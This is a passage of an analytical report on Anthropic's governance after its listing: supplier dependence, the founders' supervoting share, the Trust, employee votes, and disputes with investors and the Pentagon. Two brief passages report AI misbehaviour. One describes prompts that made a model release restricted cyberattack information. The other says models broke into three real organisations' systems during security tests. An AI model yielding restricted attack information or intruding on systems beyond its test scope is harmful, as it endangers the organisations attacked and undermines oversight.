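Google is more important than its share of the total suggests, however, because it designed the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. Together, the Google contract and the Broadcom leases make up nearly a third of the total. Anthropic also said that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Having many suppliers helps Anthropic much more when it is deciding where to put new work than when it wants to move a model that already runs on one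 company's chips.

Long contracts can protect a buyer as well as a seller. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel their leases unless the other defaults. The published terms for Google and Amazon are less reassuring because they mostly cover what Anthropic owes. Anthropic still listed among its business risks that a supplier could cut off its compute or change the price. If Amazon withheld capacity it had promised, Anthropic might be able to cancel the contract or sue, but damages would not give it the computing power to train a model.

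The strongest reason to doubt that Amazon and Google would pressure Anthropic is how much revenue they would lose. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* describes a report that one Anthropic deal made up more than 40% of Google's cloud backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to pay. The minimum commitment to Google in the prospectus is lower, but would still have been about a quarter of that backlog. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon is about 19% of Amazon's backlog.

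Amazon has even more at stake as an investor. In early December 2026, its Anthropic stock and notes were worth $386 billion, or 13.6% of Amazon's own market value, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*. If a dispute between the companies made Anthropic's shares fall 10%, Amazon would lose about $38.6 billion on paper, equal to three and a half years of Anthropic's minimum payments. Amazon was also borrowing heavily to pay for data centres and couldn't yet sell its Anthropic shares to raise cash.

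Broadcom has a similar problem because it guaranteed part of the debt behind a $63 billion chip-leasing deal. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that the suppliers have the advantage in these deals, because Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether it uses it or not. The suppliers have that advantage as long as Anthropic can pay. If it can't, they will have spent enormous sums on equipment that may be hard to rent to anyone else.

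These losses would discourage a supplier from anything that could seriously damage Anthropic, but wouldn't stop it from taking a slightly larger fee or asking for earlier access to a model. Amazon's investment could even give it a reason to press Anthropic to grow faster, because it gains whenever the shares rise. Amazon wouldn't have to make threats, since Anthropic's managers know how much they need it.

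Taking away suppliers' votes does very little to limit this influence. Microsoft and SpaceXAI could also refuse to sell Anthropic more compute, although Microsoft's investment is far smaller than Amazon's and SpaceXAI's influence comes from its supply contract. Anthropic has reduced its dependence mostly by signing more suppliers and keeping a large cash reserve.

### What evidence would show influence

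Large contracts and high fees are evidence of dependence, since any company that needed this much compute would have them. To show influence, someone would have to connect a supplier's wishes to a decision that Anthropic would otherwise have made differently. Several kinds of evidence could do this:

- a contract that lets a supplier delay or veto a model release, a safety policy or a deal with one of its rivals
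- messages in which a supplier offers or withholds chips, money or promotion in exchange for such a decision
- a change of policy soon after a supplier objected, when Anthropic had no other good reason to change it
- worse prices or slower deliveries for Anthropic than for similar customers after it refused a request

If Anthropic repeatedly made choices that cost its suppliers money, and the suppliers kept delivering chips on the same terms, they would probably have little power over it. A public quarrel would be better evidence than years of agreement of how much influence they have, because a company that always does what its suppliers want may just want the same things.

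No contract or message of the kinds listed above has become public. The higher marketplace fees and the cloud providers' reluctance to provide more capacity are worth investigating, but both have ordinary commercial explanations. Outsiders would need to compare Anthropic's prices and delivery dates with those of other large customers to test those explanations, but Anthropic removed many of its prices from the contracts it published.

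## The case that control passed to the founders

Outsiders can read the founders' power in Anthropic's charter, but they have to infer the suppliers' influence from contracts and fees. The founders' power is also recent. Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO at the start of June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and its first draft contained no special share for them. A deal lawyer who compared all seven drafts found that Anthropic added the share in a later amendment (The Legal 500, *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*, 2026). In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company wanted to help insulate Dario Amodei and the other founders from outside stockholders' pressure.

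The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the founders had split their part of the company about evenly, so each owned only a small stake. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. With one vote per share, the seven together would have had about 22% of the votes at the listing, and about 4.5% after giving those shares away.

The founders couldn't have created the new share alone. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment of this kind needs the approval of the board and of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and the founders held only about a quarter of that stock. Holders of at least another quarter must have voted for it or signed earlier agreements that committed them to accept it. Some of those votes may have come from employees, but outside investors probably helped give the founders control.

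### The five classes of stock

Anthropic had five classes of common stock when it listed:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders, financial investors | One per share, but 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full | Does not convert |
| N | Amazon, Google, other strategic investors, the Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
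| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends when too few founders remain |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None | Ends with Class F |

The general vote covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole, such as stockholder proposals and the election of directors outside the Trust's group.

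The underwriters used their whole option to buy extra stock, so buyers in the IPO received 1.127 billion Class A shares, according to Anthropic (2026). They paid $83 a share, about $93.5 billion in total, for roughly 15% of Class A, which carries a little over 7% of the general vote.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its charitable Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. If Anthropic had used Class A shares, whoever ran the fund would have had one of the largest blocks of ordinary votes.

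### How the founders' share votes

Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the charter resets the Class F share's number of votes for each stockholder vote, so that it always has 50.1% of the votes available. If 7.5 billion Class A shares can vote, the Class F share has about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 2.5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion. If the founders held only ordinary shares, the same issue would cut their voting power from about 22% to about 17%.

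Each member of Founder LLC has one vote, and a majority decides how the LLC votes its share, although some decisions need a larger majority. The members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos points out that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

The founders also have the votes attached to their own Class A shares, which they can cast differently from the Class F share. Each holds about 3.2% of Class A, and since Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, that gives each founder about 1.6% of the total. The table shows what they can muster, assuming that every stockholder votes:

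| Situation | Class F | Founders' own shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven agree | 50.1% | 11.2% | 61.3% |
| Four agree, and everyone else opposes them | 50.1% | 6.4% | 56.5% |
| The same, after the founders give away 80% of their shares | 50.1% | 1.3% | 51.4% |

Many small stockholders don't vote, so the founders' share of the votes cast would usually be higher than their share of all votes. The founders may also keep some votes on shares they donate. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares owned by charitable funds, which means he can vote those shares and the funds can't withdraw that right.

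No founder can decide the internal vote alone. Dario Amodei needs three of the other six founders to vote with him, so even with his sister's vote he needs two more. The prospectus includes estimates that add each founder's own votes to a portion of the Class F share. Libnanews warns that these estimates are easy to misread. A seventh of the 50.1% Class F share is about 7.2%, but a founder who loses the internal vote directs none of that share.

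#### When the founders cannot agree

If no position wins a majority inside Founder LLC, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided enough holders take part. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split three to three over a proposal for outside testing of every new model. If 58% of the Class A votes cast favour the proposal, 58% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes.

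Public stockholders can therefore decide a question when the founders are deadlocked. This won't happen often, because seven people voting yes or no can't tie unless someone abstains. It becomes more likely if a founder leaves and an even number remain.

### What the founders can decide

Founder LLC controls the general vote, but many of Anthropic's most important decisions never go to one:

| Decision | Who makes it |
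|---|---|
| Electing and removing four directors | The Trust, with a further approval for one seat |
| Electing the other three directors | The general vote, which Founder LLC can decide |
| Stockholder proposals | The general vote |
| Most charter changes, and a sale of the company | The board first, then stockholders |
| Dismissing the chief executive, large contracts, company strategy | The board |
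| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees, by majority vote |

The founders' clearest gain is the power to fill three board seats. In the first draft of the prospectus, which had no Class F share, public stockholders could have had a real say in who filled those seats. If Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital holds one of the three, she now needs the founders' support to keep it.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that one of the Trust's seats requires extra approval. If that approval must come from the founders or directors they elect, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

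The Trust's four directors could still outvote the other three and dismiss any founder, including Dario Amodei, from a management job. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, accepted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a crisis like OpenAI's could also happen at Anthropic.

The founders have enough votes to block almost anything other stockholders want, but not enough to run the board against the Trust's wishes. If the four Trust-elected directors voted to delay a model and the other three objected, the delay would go ahead. The founders could replace those three directors, but their side would still lose four to three.

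The founders' jobs give them more practical influence. All seven work at Anthropic, and they include its chief executive, president, chief compute officer, chief science officer and chief architect. Directors who meet periodically depend on people in these jobs to tell them what a model can do and how long testing will take. The trustees are further from the company's daily work, and two of the four had served for less than half a year at the time of the listing. Ben Bernanke joined the Trust in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

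#### Why Anthropic is a "controlled company"

Nasdaq treats a listed company as "controlled" if one person, group or company has more than half the voting power to elect directors. A controlled company need not follow some of the exchange's rules, including the requirement that independent directors oversee board nominations.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic qualifies for the exemptions because the Trust can elect most of the board. The Legal 500 instead attributes the status to the Class F share, which it notes Anthropic planned to issue just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply from listing. The difference could matter later because, if the status depends on the Trust, Anthropic can keep it after the founders' share is gone.

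According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee. Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee. Amodei can't veto their choice, but the Trust's independence has helped put a founder on the committee that gets this notice.

### Who can now override the Trust

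Before the listing, the founders would have needed investors' help to change or end the Trust's powers against the trustees' wishes. They now need employees' help instead. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

Employees vote through Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so someone who has pledged nothing would have few or no votes. Early employees received stock when it was cheap, so those who made large pledges probably have the most say.

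This is nearly the reverse of the old group votes in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Employees now have a say and investors no longer do, but the founders are still part of the process.

These employees may protect the mission, since they have pledged some of their wealth to charity and many could easily find another job if they resigned. But a charity that expects to receive Anthropic shares benefits when the price rises, so even a large pledge doesn't remove the temptation to put growth first. The employees also work for the founders and may side with them, as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

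A similar crisis at Anthropic would be the Trust's hardest test. Suppose the Trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, and most of the founders and employees wanted him back. They could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did, but they could also try to override the Trust.

The founders and employees might not be able to override the Trust quickly. If the override required a charter amendment, the Trust's directors could refuse to propose one. But if the founders and employees could amend the Trust Agreement directly, they could take away the trustees' powers while the Trust's directors still held a majority of the board.

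#### Whether outside investors can do it alone

Outside investors on their own can't override the Trust. Even if every Class A holder other than the founders voted together, they would have only 38.7% of the general vote, and that figure includes shares held by employees. Amazon and Google couldn't add to that, because their Class N shares have no vote on such matters. Buying more Class A shares wouldn't help either, because the whole class never has more than 49.9% of the vote.

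A deadlock among the founders could let outsiders win an ordinary stockholder vote, but it wouldn't give them the employees' Class E votes or a majority of the board.

Fried and Reiter defended the override as a protection for investors before the founders' share became public knowledge. After the listing, trustees who harmed investors would have to worry about losing the support of the founders and employees, but would have much less reason to fear investors.

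### How the founders' share ends

The Class F share has no fixed end date. Under the charter, its wind-up begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes back the share without payment 450 days later, so the two periods together last about a year and a half. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

The 90 days would begin only after five of the seven founders had left. If four left, the other three would still control the share, and two of them could direct it under the ordinary majority rule. If those two had already given away 80% of their stock, they would together own about 0.7% of Anthropic and decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote.

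The number could temporarily fall even lower. If the share keeps its votes during the 450 days, the one or two founders left in the company could direct it until the period ended. A long transition gives the directors and trustees time to prepare, but it makes Anthropic depend on very few people just after most of its leaders have left.

The board may be able to bring this forward. Financial Express describes the vote inside Founder LLC as belonging to each "continuing founder", which suggests that founders have to stay at Anthropic to keep their votes. If so, the board could start the 90 days by dismissing five founders. It is hard to imagine a board doing that, but the possibility would give the Trust's directors some power over Founder LLC as well.

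But the founders will not lose their votes through the passage of time alone. Mowshowitz expects the votes to last well beyond when Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive. If he is right, the founders will have their votes throughout the period for which Anthropic designed the Trust.

#### After the founders have gone

Once the Class F share ends, Class A holders will elect the directors outside the Trust's group and decide general matters. Class E will end too, so employees will lose their special votes. The Trust will still elect a majority of the board unless someone has changed its powers under the charter's separate conditions for doing so. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will then run the company.

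Anthropic has also made it harder for stockholders to replace the remaining directors quickly. According to KSL, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. With seven directors, two or three would face election each year. If the three directors chosen by Class A holders sat in different groups, a hostile bidder would have to win at three annual meetings to replace them all, and would still have only three of seven seats.

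Many companies once used these staggered boards to resist takeovers. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, which makes them more responsive to stockholders on matters such as pay and strategy. Anthropic will instead switch to a staggered board when its public stockholders gain control of the general vote.

The filing also covers the possibility that the Trust's Class T stock ends or is transferred to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public-benefit purpose. Those provisions would restrain a new owner much less than the Trust does.

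### Meta, SpaceX and the New York Times Company

Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic differs from most of them because its founders' votes do not depend on how many shares they own.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's control comes from shares that carry ten votes each, so he gives up votes if he sells enough of them. In October 2026, Meta announced it would issue non-voting Class C shares to all its stockholders, which would let him sell or donate stock without losing votes. A stockholder sued within days. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also ended up in court when they tried to add similar protection seven years after the company listed.

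Anthropic created the Class F share before it sold any stock to the public, so its founders can sell or donate nearly all their shares without asking stockholders for a new arrangement. Everyone who bought in the IPO could read the terms first. The Legal 500 recommends the same timing to other founders.

SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, whereas each of Anthropic's founders has to win over at least three colleagues. That is a real limit on Dario Amodei, but it helps outside stockholders less, because they would find it just as hard to outvote seven founders who agree as to outvote one.

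The New York Times Company is closer to Anthropic in its aims. A trust for the Ochs-Sulzberger family owns most of its Class B shares, whose holders elect about 70% of the board. This arrangement is meant partly to protect the newspaper's independence. But holders of the public Class A shares elect the rest of the board on their own, while Anthropic's public stockholders can't choose any director unless the founders agree with them or fail to reach a majority.

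### Whether the founders need this protection

Anthropic defends the Class F share by pointing to the seven people who control it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, although they could have sold the company or gone elsewhere. Anthropic also says its culture is "low-ego" and "truth-seeking".

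The best argument for the founders' control is that public stockholders may dislike paying for safety. A fund that reports results every quarter could reasonably object to a six-month delay with no obvious benefit, and might support directors who promised to avoid another. The founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, so they have less to gain personally from a higher share price.

But the Trust already offered much of this protection. In the first draft, it elected most of the board, and investors could have won at most three seats. The founders' share therefore mainly protects against trustees who choose poor directors or give in to investors. If the founders themselves become the problem, their share makes the Trust's job harder, because no group of outside stockholders can help the trustees by voting against the founders.

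The main objection to protecting managers from investors is that stockholders, though often short-sighted, can replace directors who fail to supervise the people running a company. At Anthropic, the managers can choose three of the seven directors who are meant to supervise them. The managers are longtime friends, and two are siblings, which could make them less likely to challenge one another. Their pledges to charity could also give them less reason to worry about decisions that lose stockholders money.

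The prospectus warns that the arrangement could discourage an unwanted merger or tender offer (a bid made directly to stockholders for their shares) and make it harder for stockholders to remove directors. It also says that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News.

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many American public pension funds, asked Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange to make newly listed companies end them within seven years. The Class F share has no such deadline. The Legal 500 expects proxy advisers, the firms that tell large investors how to vote, to ask first about deadlocks among the founders, and was impressed that Anthropic lets public stockholders break them. This is a fairly small concession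 because seven founders will seldom tie.

Ritter's figures offer some support for founder control. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of very promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the better results. Three years is also too short to show what happens when founders stay in control for decades.

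Meta's record is a better guide to what could go wrong. For years it resisted stockholders who urged it at annual meetings to be more careful about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims over the issue. If Anthropic's stockholders proposed an independent audit of its safety testing, the founders could defeat the proposal by 61.3% to 38.7% even if every outside Class A holder voted for it.

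## What happened when investors' interests and the company's choices diverged

Anthropic created the founders' special share only in the autumn of 2026, so it has almost no record. The older limits were already in force when the company made several decisions that investors disliked or had reason to dislike. Those decisions are better evidence of how the limits work than the wording of the charter. But most of them cost investors very little, so investors had no strong reason to test their power.

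### Money from the Gulf

In 2024 Anthropic turned down investment from Saudi Arabia on national-security grounds. In July 2025, however, Dario Amodei told employees in a Slack message, which soon leaked, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes him as saying that the region had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Amodei accepted that the money would enrich dictators. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

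He wanted the investments to be "purely financial", with no leverage over the company. But he saw that investors could gain it without votes or board seats, because the company has a reason to keep a fund happy if it might invest again in the next round. He called this "soft power". He also worried that the largest sums might come only if Anthropic agreed to "some of these other things", probably meaning business partnerships like those its rivals were forming. Kurko's example is OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, which had a state-owned UAE group among its backers.

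Less than six weeks after the leak, Anthropic (2025) listed Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the significant investors in its Series F round. *QIA Expands Stake in Claude Maker Anthropic via $65B Funding Round* (Abdelsalam, 2026) reports that the fund also invested in the next two rounds. MGX, an AI investor from Abu Dhabi, co-led Series G in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM, and joined Series H in May. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that MGX's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and that MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

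Anthropic changed its policy because it needed capital, before any Gulf investor had made a demand, and limits on voting could not prevent that. These limits may even have made the change easier, because Amodei could tell his staff that the new investors would get no control. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Qatar or the UAE received anything except stock. But both invested again in later rounds, and Amodei had expected repeat investment to create soft power.

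By the middle of 2026, any power investors had to influence Anthropic by threatening to withhold money was weak. According to thezvi, the company still had all but about $9.4 billion of the money it had raised. With that much cash, it wouldn't have worried if a Gulf fund threatened to skip the next round. Amodei could not have counted on this in July 2025, when revenue was far smaller.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

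In the dispute over military use of Claude, investors openly disagreed with management's approach. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed:

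| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses publicly |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with it |
| 3 March | The department formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
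| 26 March | The court blocks these measures for the time being |
| 27 August | The court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |

#### What investors wanted

Most of the investors who spoke to the press wanted a settlement. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors, while some investors called their contacts in the administration. Several were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials, and one person who knew about the discussions called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

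Investors who wanted a settlement didn't necessarily want Anthropic to give up its two restrictions. Investors told Anthropic they still supported it, and some thought Amodei couldn't give in without losing employees and customers who admired his stance. Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found no common view. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

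Amazon had more money at stake than any other investor. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked to Amodei about the dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Other investors also stayed silent in public, though one said Anthropic had asked for this. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth to express concern, but its letter didn't name Anthropic.

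#### What Anthropic did

Anthropic softened its tone but kept both restrictions. On 3 March Amodei told investors that the company would keep looking for a solution, and The Information saw signs that Anthropic was trying to negotiate a compromise. Fortune (2026) reported that two days later he apologised for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had accused OpenAI of lying about its own Pentagon deal. Investors' complaints about his diplomacy may have encouraged the apology, but the memo had also upset people who sympathised with Anthropic.

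The company's willingness to lose money is harder to judge. The contract was worth about 1% of annual revenue, so losing it would hardly have hurt investors. But Anthropic feared that the designation, if it took full effect, would cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. Investors and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with their worries. Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei refused, so Amodei took a serious financial risk.

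The dispute is decent evidence that investors couldn't dictate Anthropic's policy on military use, but not strong evidence that the Trust or the charter stopped them. The investors never agreed on a demand, and the accounts of the dispute mention no action by the trustees. An ordinary company whose founder had the support of his staff and customers might have done the same.

The refusal did not end up costing investors much. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and Anthropic's annual revenue rate had already risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in the few weeks before Reuters reported on the dispute. In August the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. Whitford (2026) noted in *US judge's forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation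 not courts' final word* that a related case was still pending and that the government could appeal.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon had a much larger effect on Anthropic, without using any of its rights as an investor. Amazon researchers had found a series of prompts that made Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, give out restricted information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this on a Thursday. By Friday evening the Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or its underlying model, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees, so the company shut down both models for everyone.

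Amodei argued that the flaw was narrow. The White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

Amazon, an investor without a vote, therefore helped bring about a result that management had rejected, though it is unclear whether Amazon wanted that result. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion, and Amazon said governments often consult it on security risks. GeekWire cites a report that at least five companies had raised concerns. The shutdown also hurt Amazon, which sells Claude and owned a large part of Anthropic.

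Amazon's influence in this case came from its technical knowledge and its access to officials. A large cloud company that had never invested in Anthropic could have given the same warning, so removing investors' votes does not protect against this kind of influence. Amazon was also more cautious than Anthropic's management, which wanted to keep selling a model that Amazon, its biggest investor, thought was unsafe. Most arguments for Anthropic's structure assume the opposite, that investors will push for speed and management will hold back.

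### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. When the company published the first version in September 2023, it wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum, and dropped that commitment. It replaced a fixed trigger for stopping training with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

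Some readers asked whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause development even if others didn't. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, one reader quoted an earlier article that described such policies as commitments to delay development "if needed" until protections were ready. The reader thought it would be odd to interpret this as an offer to delay only if everyone else did.

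#### Who approved the change

The previous version of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the trustees could advise against the rewrite but not block it. They had elected at most half of the directors by then, so they couldn't have relied on a board majority either. Semafor quotes a board member who defended the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

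The rewrite also gave the Trust a new role. Anthropic may now justify going ahead with a model partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what competitors' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the Trust must approve such decisions. This right is stronger than a right to be consulted but narrower in scope, since it lets the trustees object to only one decision under the policy. The company can still change the policy itself, and by July 2026 it had done so four more times.

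#### Investors or competitors

Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy supports this explanation, because it contains a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Under the policy, Anthropic measures its models' risks against those of rivals' models, which would be an odd way to satisfy investors who simply wanted the company to stop slowing down for safety.

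Nothing in these accounts connects an investor to the change, but the timing leaves some room for doubt. Anthropic announced its $30 billion Series G in the same month, and a company that might stop training its main product is harder to sell to investors. However, investors had already bought shares at a $183 billion valuation while the pledge was in force, so the pledge hadn't scared them away.

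Competition and investor pressure are also hard to separate, since investors lose money when a company falls behind. Anthropic's managers might have dropped the pledge because they thought a safety-minded company had to stay near the front, and investors would have been just as pleased as if the managers had done it for them. The limits on investors did not protect the pledge because they only govern who can choose directors and do not require directors to keep particular promises.

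### The pauses before the listing

In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, the company's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which it trains models by rewarding success.

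Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its IPO, so investors had good reason to want strong results that summer. The company's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, or roughly 13% a month. A pause that delayed all of the company's growth by one month would have reduced third-quarter revenue by about $2 billion. The actual pause affected only part of its training and testing, so it probably cost much less. Mowshowitz blames the quarter's slower growth mainly on Anthropic's models being weaker than its rivals'.

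Anthropic was willing to accept some delay shortly before a listing, but the pause doesn't show that the company overrode its investors. Another break-in during the sale could have cost them far more than losing a few weeks of training, so a board that cared only about the share price might have made the same decision.

#### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, about ten weeks before the listing, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to thezvi, the prospectus makes clear that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

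Investors had little to object to. Outside evaluators are cheap for a company of this size. A slowdown that applied to every company would delay Anthropic's sales but wouldn't let rivals overtake it, and it might reduce what each company had to spend on chips. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* reported in the week of the IPO that some employees went further and called for Anthropic to slow its training.

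Anthropic's draft filing gives two examples of sales it gave up for safety or research, according to The Straits Times. It offered Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only through a limited programme, and it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. These were real sacrifices, but each decision also had a business case. A model that helps criminals attack companies is a legal risk, and Anthropic was so short of computing power that it had to choose among products anyway. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

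### Votes, lawsuits and the Trust's own directors

The reports on these episodes describe phone calls, meetings and complaints to journalists. They don't mention an investor veto, a stockholder lawsuit, a vote against management, the removal of a director, or any occasion on which the trustees openly opposed management.

Stockholders must have voted on at least one important matter, the creation of the founders' share, and approved it. Those who voted for it gave up influence in return for a listing that would let them sell their shares, which suggests that investors weren't waiting for a chance to take control.

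Jesse Fried told DT Next that the same changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority, and that a founder-controlled board committee can now help overrule one of the Trust's four board appointments. If every director voted, the three directors the Trust had not elected needed the vote of at least one of the four it had elected to approve the changes. If the old rule requiring 75% of the board still applied, at least three of those four must have agreed.

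So at least one director the Trust had chosen probably helped to reduce its power, which casts doubt on the assumption that directors elected by the Trust will defend its authority against management. This does not prove that those directors were weak, since they may have thought that the founders would protect the mission, or received something in exchange. Fried added that the changes don't "fundamentally change the governance of the company".

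### Why a quiet record is hard to read

Strong limits would explain the absence of open conflict, because investors who knew they couldn't win a vote wouldn't waste money on one and would call Amodei instead. But the absence could also mean that investors were content. Suppose the chance of a quiet record was 90% if the limits were strong, and 85% if they were weak but investors agreed with the company. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of strong limits at only about 51%.

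The rise in Anthropic's valuation gave investors good reason not to challenge its managers. The company was valued at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, despite the Pentagon dispute between those dates. A 1% stake worth $3.8 billion in February was worth about $9 billion in May, after allowing for the new shares sold in Series H.

The company had also attracted investors who were likely to agree with it. Many early investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Everyone who invested after 2023 could read about the Trust first. Investors who changed their minds could sell, because other buyers were eager for the shares. One of the six people Mathews interviewed had recently done so.

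A safety decision would test the limits better if it cost investors a lot of money over a long period, the share price fell, and the biggest shareholders were united against it. If Anthropic kept to its decision and the directors and trustees kept their seats, the limits would be much of the reason. The Pentagon dispute began to resemble such a test for a few weeks, but investors were divided and the business kept growing.

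Outsiders will also have better records, because a listed American company must report stockholder vote results and director departures within four business days.

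## How investors priced shares with little or no control

Share prices are another way to judge the limits. If investors expected to lose money by having no say, they should have paid less for Anthropic's stock. A control discount is the amount by which having little or no say lowers a share's value.

### How researchers measure the discount

Some companies list two classes of stock with the same dividends but different voting rights. If the voting share trades at $105 and the non-voting share at $100, the vote adds 5% to the price. The company's sales, its managers and market conditions affect both shares alike, so the gap mostly reflects the value of the vote.

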